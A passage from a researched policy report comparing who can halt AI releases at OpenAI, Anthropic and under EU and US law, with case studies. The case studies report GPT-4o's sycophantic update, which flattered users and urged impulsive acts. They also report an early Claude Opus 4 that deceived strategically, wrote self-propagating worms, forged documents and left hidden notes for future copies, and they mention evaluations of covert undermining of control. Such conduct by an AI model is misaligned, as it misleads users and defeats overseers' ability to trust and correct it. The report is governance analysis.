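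Even so, the committee learns about a model mainly from the company that wants to release it. Boards do better with their own evidence, as Garfagnini and colleagues' model suggests, but they need staff to gather it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people.

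The committee is also less separate from the business than its place in the foundation suggests. Delaware required only two foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the business's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings without a vote. Many of the other foundation directors serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who do, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

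Neither Delaware's list nor the Preparedness Framework names anyone who can lift a halt the committee has imposed. The foundation's full board probably could, since the committee is part of it. Altman would have a harder time withdrawing the committee's power than a chief executive who had only promised to respect a reviewer's veto, because OpenAI made its commitments to two state governments. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant governance changes, but the list does not add a right to refuse them.

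OpenAI's published release procedure, the Preparedness Framework, is six months older than these agreements and doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written later to comply with Californian and European law, refers readers to the older procedure. Important changes to the newer framework's own rules also go to the committee "for oversight", which may or may not include a right to reject them. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise the Preparedness Framework, but Stokel-Walker was still describing the same chain of decisions in November.

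Kolter described the power more mildly than Delaware did, telling O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Taken literally, a power to request is only advisory. He may have been speaking loosely, or describing how the committee prefers to work, since people who can order a halt often need only ask. He also thought that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, its earlier authority to "delay" a release was already close to a veto, and the October 2025 agreements mainly made that veto harder to remove.

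### Anthropic's executives and its trust

Anthropic leaves more to its executives. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have approved the report.

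The Responsible Scaling Officer may have the most immediate veto in the policy. The officer's duties include approving relevant release decisions, so if a release needs both the officer's signature and a second person's, either can stop it by refusing. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between them. The officer is also an employee, and nothing in the policy prevents the company from replacing the officer after an unwelcome refusal.

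The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, also has a veto in one situation. Anthropic may find that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, but justify going ahead because its own models add comparatively little to that risk. The policy calls this argument marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's rule for matching a careless rival requires no such approval.

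A veto makes sense here because almost any company in a race can argue that somebody else would do the same thing anyway. However, the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would presumably decide whether that argument had played a "major" role. Executives who wanted to avoid a vote could try to justify their decision on other grounds.

The Trust gained some lesser powers in April 2026, according to the policy history in Anthropic (2026). It can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, it must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. It can also declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much. For the most capable models, Anthropic must then obtain an outside review. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board can also trigger this requirement.

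These reviews may come too late to affect a decision. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The executives will usually have approved the report by then. Anthropic hopes reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

The Trust's greatest power, choosing most of the board, takes even longer to use. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and according to Stokel-Walker's account of its prospectus, the Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three. A Trust that opposed a release could therefore install a new majority on the board, which could then overrule or dismiss the chief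 executive, but all this could hardly happen in the days before a launch.

The power to dismiss a chief executive is also awkward to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the first trustees. Frazier also said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

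### Anthropic's retreat from a fixed rule

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy relied more on a rule than on anyone's judgment. They committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. A February 2026 rewrite ended that commitment and separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company does not promise to meet the standard it recommends for the industry alone.

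Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In Sahoo and colleagues' model, an institution that restrains itself alone likewise ends up worse off than its rivals. The argument is persuasive, but it also very much suits a company that wants to release its next model.

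Two promises to delay remain, both concerning models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will hold back until its own are at least as good. Both promises depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors. The policy allows Anthropic to pause in any other circumstances but doesn't require it to.

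*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can now use its Risk Reports to signal publicly that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high, even while it proceeds. To that extent, Anthropic has replaced a block on its own actions with a ​public warning to others.

Anthropic's own staff may be the most attentive readers of that flag. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report in full, and they can report violations anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An executive who expects 200 informed colleagues to read his reasoning has some incentive to make it good. But the July 2026 version reduced the number of staff who get the full report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled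 to it, and now most get a version with a few passages removed.

The table sets the two companies' rules side by side.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advise on a release | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who draft and criticise the Risk Report |
| Decide on a release | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Halt any release from outside management | Safety and Security Committee; the board can also reverse a decision | Nobody named in the policy |
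| Withhold a required approval in special cases | Nobody named | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Lift a halt or overrule a refusal | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Choose the directors | The foundation chooses all the business's directors | The Trust chooses four of seven |
| Change the release rules | Chief executive or delegate, after the advisory group's recommendation | Board, after consulting the Trust |

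OpenAI's committee has more power over a single release, while Anthropic's board and Trust have more say over changes to the rules. Anthropic's executives also can't cite a rival's recklessness as a justification without asking the board and Trust.

### Other companies

Such a table is harder to fill in for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve safety frameworks, including those of all four companies. The researchers found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. They also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

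The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, their reasons, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion, making 780 entries in all. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

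The median score for governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight, was 20 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75 per cent on governance, a bigger improvement over the median than in any other part of the study. Much of the weakness is therefore a matter of choice, because a company can write down who can stop a release without any scientific discovery, and could copy a competitor for most of these practices.

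Few of the twelve companies had anyone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive dedicated to risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25 per cent because they mentioned a similar role without describing it in detail. The study lists no such role at the other companies, which include Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

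Vague wording also gives companies a legal advantage. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that has promised only to consider a pause is unlikely to violate its framework by deciding not to pause.

The scores should be read with some caution. All the researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they based their criteria on a standard that one of them had helped to write. They gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality, so a company could improve its score by describing a weak committee more fully. The results are also somewhat out of date. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and because the study covered only frameworks, it would probably give OpenAI no credit for a power that appears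 in agreements with state governments.

### What the documents leave out

None of these documents shows whether anyone has used the powers they grant. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. His silence is consistent with a committee that has never reviewed a dangerous model, one that gets what it wants by asking, or one that is reluctant to delay a launch. Outsiders have little other evidence. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, AI companies are "not required to make very much public" about how they are governed.

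It would help to know how many releases changed after an objection, but neither company's rules require it to publish that number. A company could publish it without revealing anything about its models, and could wait a year if it feared embarrassment over a recent launch.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it has followed its policy. The check covers the main procedures but not the substance of decisions. It could confirm that the Trust received every Risk Report on time, but it would not show whether the Trust had ever changed the executives' minds.

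## What contracts and laws let outside evaluators and governments do

Outsiders need to see a company's models and internal data to know whether the models are safe, and not just whether the company followed its own procedures. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The published terms give them far more access than before and usually a right to publish, but no power to stop a training run or a release.

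### METR at Anthropic

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members have company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into each category.

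METR's earlier terms were worse. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it redacted nothing.

Anthropic redacted a great deal from the next major report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions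 freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

According to the report, Anthropic's right covers "any non-public information", which is much broader than a few categories fixed in advance. METR began this work two months before the October announcement, so older terms may have applied. If they didn't, the categories must be very wide.

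METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with its client.

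### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details of all four.

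| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitors | Its findings, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | One report, subject to redaction, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
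| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, which begin in early December. OpenAI decides each request, and Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

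The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that testing only the final version misses them. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, but it can't tell the public what it finds there.

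Transluce can report its concerns to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. It may also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Because the committee can halt a release, this arrangement is the closest any of the evaluators comes to a veto.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz is most doubtful about Goodfire, whose role looks to him like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

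### How publication gives an adviser leverage

Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of in three months, is worth $200 million to a company. An evaluator finds a flaw that the company expects to cost it $60 million. If she reports the flaw privately, the chief executive will release the model now. If she can publish, and publication would cost the company another $150 million in lost customers, recruits and goodwill among officials, he will wait.

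The evaluator can't veto a release whether or not her report is published, but publication exposes the company to bad publicity if it overrides her. The chief executive will accept that publicity if an early release is worth $1 billion, and publication is even less of a deterrent if customers don't read the report or can't understand it.

An evaluator's right to disclose redactions gives a company some reason to redact less, because readers who learn that it removed important evidence may assume the evidence was bad. Apollo calls this kind of openness about an evaluator's own limits "meta-transparency". METR's experience suggests that readers' suspicion is a fairly weak deterrent, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence anyway.

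Publishing an outside review can still correct what a company says about itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

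METR published this correction on November 5, nearly four months after the mid-July models it concerned. If the models had been dangerous, the public would not have found out until then. Evaluators who work inside the company can raise a concern with staff much sooner, but that warning is again private.

A company that wants a favourable public verdict also has a reason to give evaluators better evidence. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's previous Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied an unpublished supplement with the survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results.

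In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

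Gyges is right about the formal position. In practice, METR criticised Anthropic publicly in May and had more access by the autumn, so the company has not punished METR for candour so far. This evidence covers only a few months, during which Anthropic was asking the public to trust its openness. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

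### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can investigate a company without the company's permission. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

A case can begin when a panel of independent scientists sends the Commission a "qualified alert", which Article 90 of the Act allows if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate an EU-wide risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and request access to the source code.

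Article 93 then allows the Commission to request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, withdrawal is a harsher step but need only be "necessary and appropriate".

The Commission can back these requests with fines. A developer that refuses one, or denies the Commission access for an evaluation, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

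The Commission's main weakness is timing. Developers do not need its approval to release a model, and the model stays on sale unless the Commission acts. Like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's theory, it can only step in later. That works for a service that a company can switch off in Europe, but not for published model weights. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may have no authority over a model used only in its developer's own laboratory.

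### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14 of the same Act gives power to the individuals who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants, decide who gets credit or assist the police. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can halt the system with a stop button or similar control.

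Besides a stop button, the Act requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They do less to ensure that the overseer wants to intervene or has more than fourteen seconds to think about each case.

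For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so either can block the action by refusing. It allows exceptions for policing and border control where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

An overseer under Article 14 of the EU AI Act can reject a decision or halt the system, but can't keep the product off the market. The Article also probably wouldn't help an engineer whose coding agent is about to delete a live database, because it covers only high-risk systems and ordinary software maintenance is unlikely to count as a high-risk use. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses.

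### A voluntary review in the United States

In 2026, the US federal government set up a review of AI models before their release, but companies choose whether to take part (Dent, 2026). Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* reports that OpenAI agreed in June to comply with President Trump's executive order.

Officials who find a serious problem under such an arrangement have only advisory authority. The company can repair the model, delay it or release it unchanged, and the government would need some other law to block the release. A company that sells to the government or fears stricter regulation may well follow the officials' advice. But an official who reports privately has less leverage than METR, which can embarrass a company in public.

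Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge would still allow them to override every warning they receive.

### What California can punish and what it might block

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company breaks these rules, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

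To win, the attorney general must prove that the company broke a rule, for example by skipping a test that its framework had promised, but does not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The Act punishes broken promises with fines and does not let the state block a release.

Anthropic proposed a stronger check in an October 15 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had signed an executive order in September giving a working group two months to suggest improvements to the state's AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan. Outside auditors would work inside the leading AI companies and report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work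 on it. Companies would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying their auditors directly, which would remove the conflict of interest in Anthropic's own contract with Accenture.

OpenAI sent its recommendations five days later. It supported auditors inside companies and controls for shutting down models, but not court orders to block models. Anthropic also thinks companies should be able to shut down their models quickly, though it warns that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort. It prefers to add narrower measures, such as switching off one AI agent or cutting off one customer.

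Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The draft would override some state laws and would not require evaluators to be licensed. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

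| Power | Who makes the final decision | What officials must show | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission, subject to the courts | That a measure is necessary and appropriate | Withdrawal from the EU market; large fines |
| US voluntary review | The company | Whatever persuades the company | The company changes or delays the model |
| California's current law | A court | That the company broke a rule or its own framework | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
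| Anthropic's proposal for California | A court | A near-term risk of catastrophic harm | A pause in release, internal use or development |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | A court | An imminent catastrophic risk | A block on the model |

In both of Anthropic's proposals, the government has only advisory authority, and a judge has the veto. If the judge accepted correct and mistaken objections at the same rates as the decision-maker in the earlier hypothetical example, the results would be no better than with an advisory reviewer. The judge has no bonus that depends on the launch date, which should improve these rates, but knows much less about AI than the chief executive.

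Much depends on how probable a catastrophe must be before a court will act. When releasing an unsafe model does 100 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, blocking is worthwhile even if the chance that the model is unsafe is only about 1 per cent. In the same example, about 30 per cent of the reviewer's objections are correct. A judge who required disaster to be more likely than not would therefore reject a typical objection from her, even though it would be well worth acting on. The words "near-term" and "imminent" also exclude dangers that build up slowly, such as a model that helps to train a less trustworthy successor.

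### Whether a government should have a veto

Supporters of a government veto can point to the weaknesses of every arrangement inside a company. A chief executive can't dismiss the attorney general or end a court's access to evidence, and officials have no shares that lose value when a launch is delayed. Officials also have reason to consider harm to the public, which a company may largely ignore.

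A government can also bind every company in its territory. In the earlier example of five rivals, each with its own reviewer, at least one company releases the dangerous model 67 per cent of the time. A single public reviewer with the same skill, whose decision binds all five, lets it through 20 per cent of the time. Binding all the companies also addresses Anthropic's complaint that a company that pauses alone loses ground to careless competitors.

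But when the public has only one reviewer, her mistakes affect everyone. If she objects to 10 per cent of safe releases, the whole country goes without them, whereas five independent reviewers with that error rate would all reject only one safe release in 100,000. A delay could do real harm if the model would have helped hospitals, or helped programmers repair security flaws before criminals found them.

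A national veto also doesn't bind foreign developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that gap is typical, blocking a model's release in California may give people a few months to prepare defences, but it can't keep the same capability from appearing elsewhere for long.

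Political misuse is harder to quantify. An official who can delay a product worth billions could demand favours unrelated to safety, such as friendlier answers about the government or a contract for an ally. The threat of a veto might be enough, and it would leave little public trace. Narrow legal grounds and an independent judge make such demands more difficult, which is the best argument for Anthropic's demanding standard of proof. The EU's "necessary and appropriate" standard gives officials much more discretion, which they could use for good or bad purposes.

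After a public release is blocked, the company may continue to use the model, and officials who examined it may want it for intelligence work or weapons research. A few companies and agencies would then have a powerful tool that the public lacked. Anthropic's proposal for California partly addresses this by letting a court stop internal use as well, but a state court would find it very hard to enforce such an order against the federal government.

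Courts move more slowly than software releases, so the rule that applies while a judge is deciding could matter as much as the standard of proof. If the company may release the model in the meantime, it can publish the weights before the hearing. A short automatic hold would prevent this. Suppose a two-week hold on a safe release does a sixth as much harm as blocking it altogether. In the example, the judge eventually clears 76 of the safe releases that the reviewer objected to, and delaying those does about as much harm as blocking 13. But the hold gives the court the chance to stop 28 unsafe releases before they become irreversible, so it is worthwhile even if an unsafe release does only half as much harm as blocking a safe one.

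## Cases in which boards or testers objected to a release

Most of these laws and contracts are too new to have much history, but boards and testers have objected to AI releases since at least 2022, and enough is public about some of those disputes to trace them from objection to result. No board is publicly known to have vetoed a release in any of these disputes. The objectors could only advise, the company bypassed them, or executives held the model back themselves.

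### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2022, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times he had heard that Microsoft started the test without the board's approval (Roose, 2024).

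The board's members could not object in advance because nobody asked them. By Kokotajlo's account, they found out from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* also describes serious problems during a test in India in late 2022.

Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, company spokesman Frank Shaw confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's unreleased flagship model. He said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. By then users already had the model, so the board could no longer prevent its release to them.

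This board had more formal authority than most, because Microsoft needed its approval. But Microsoft ran the search engine, so the rule worked only if its staff chose to wait for that approval. If the companies had built the approval into their release software, as GitHub lets a team do, the test could not have started without it.

Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a GPT-4 chatbot into Bing. Microsoft launched one anyway in early 2023. Shaw said that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the release, and both accounts may be true.

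Nobody has explained who at Microsoft decided to start the Indian test, or whether the board had the authority to stop it once it was running. Shaw mentioned a predecessor to the board, so it is not entirely clear what form the board had in 2022.

In sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former technology chief Mira Murati described what may have been another attempt to avoid a safety board. According to Futurism, she testified that chief executive Sam Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When lawyers asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". If her account is right, an executive can avoid a review without overruling anyone, by persuading a colleague that the review doesn't apply.

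### Axon's Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and other police equipment. In spring 2022, its 12-member outside ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a pilot of a drone armed with a Taser, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The majority feared that the drone might lead police to use force more often, and that they would use it disproportionately against Black, brown and other marginalised people. Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* adds that a majority opposed the pilot even after the board had considered the safeguards Axon was willing to accept.

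The vote was advisory, and a few weeks later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far bigger plan than the pilot. Axon would develop Taser drones, station them in schools and other likely targets of mass shootings, and surround those places with cameras that streamed live video. Fortune (2022) reported that Smith had been promoting the idea since at least 2019, when he put it in a book. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting its members, which the board's operating principles required.

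Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6, within a week of the announcement. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had influenced some of Axon's earlier decisions and had always known they were "advisory only". They had put up with Axon rejecting their advice before, but would not accept it rushing ahead while the board was urging it to slow down. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accuses the company of bypassing its commitment to consult them.

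Axon then paused the project. Smith said he had wanted the announcement to "initiate a conversation", and that the response had given him a deeper appreciation of the issues.

The resignations achieved what the vote had not, presumably because they embarrassed Axon. But the members who resigned could not use that pressure again, and the board lost nine of the people most likely to object to the company's next idea. By September 2023, Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

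A board that could veto pilots by majority vote would have stopped this one. It might not have stopped the announcement, since Smith was describing a product he hoped to build, and a veto over pilots and products does not cover a press release. It is unclear whether Axon paused because of the resignations or the wider criticism, and how seriously it had intended to put drones in schools.

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

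On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually candid account of how this happened.

The objectors were OpenAI's in-house expert testers, who spend time with each new model before its launch. Some of them reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about its tone and style. They had no power to stop the launch. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy.

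OpenAI therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against good results on nearly everything it measured, including automated tests and an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. OpenAI chose to launch because those users seemed to like it.

Users' approval in the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback to train the model. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI then evaluated the model partly by those ratings.

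Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in 20 is harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of harmful updates and 10 per cent of good ones. If testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is harmful rises from 5 to 24 per cent. If 80 per cent of good updates and 40 per cent of harmful ones do well in an A/B test, a good result lowers that chance to 14 per cent. But if users enjoy the fault, perhaps 95 per cent of harmful updates do well, and a good result instead raises the chance slightly, from 24 to 27 per cent.

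OpenAI monitored use of the update over the weekend and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. Late that night, staff tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then made hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems grounds for blocking a launch. It promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgments when a problem is hard to quantify, even if the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early and give feedback.

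Under these promises, OpenAI could block a release because of testers' opinions, but the testers had no veto. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a hunch was strong enough. It also did not say who had approved the April launch or how many testers had been uneasy.

The most useful missing fact is how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the testers had doubts about all five, the company could learn very little from their doubts about this one, but if they had doubts only about this one, going ahead was a serious mistake.

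### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo concluded that the model deceived people strategically more than any other it had studied. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the model tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo did not think the model could cause a catastrophe, but advised Anthropic against deploying it "either internally or externally".

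Apollo could only advise Anthropic, which largely agreed with it. In the system card for Opus 4, a public report on the model's testing, Anthropic wrote that its own staff had seen similar behaviour. The company blamed most of it on the early version's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. While investigating, staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts. Anthropic restored the data, made several other changes to the training, and released the resulting model.

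Anthropic followed the advice in that it never released the version Apollo had tested. But the advice was fairly easy to follow, because that version was unfinished and Anthropic already knew it was faulty. The company might well have made the same repairs without Apollo's advice.

Apollo had no say in the more important decision, which was whether the repairs were good enough. Anthropic released the final version without Apollo's test results for it. It relied on its own checks, including an automated audit, to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already on sale. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a strange choice" not to hire Apollo again.

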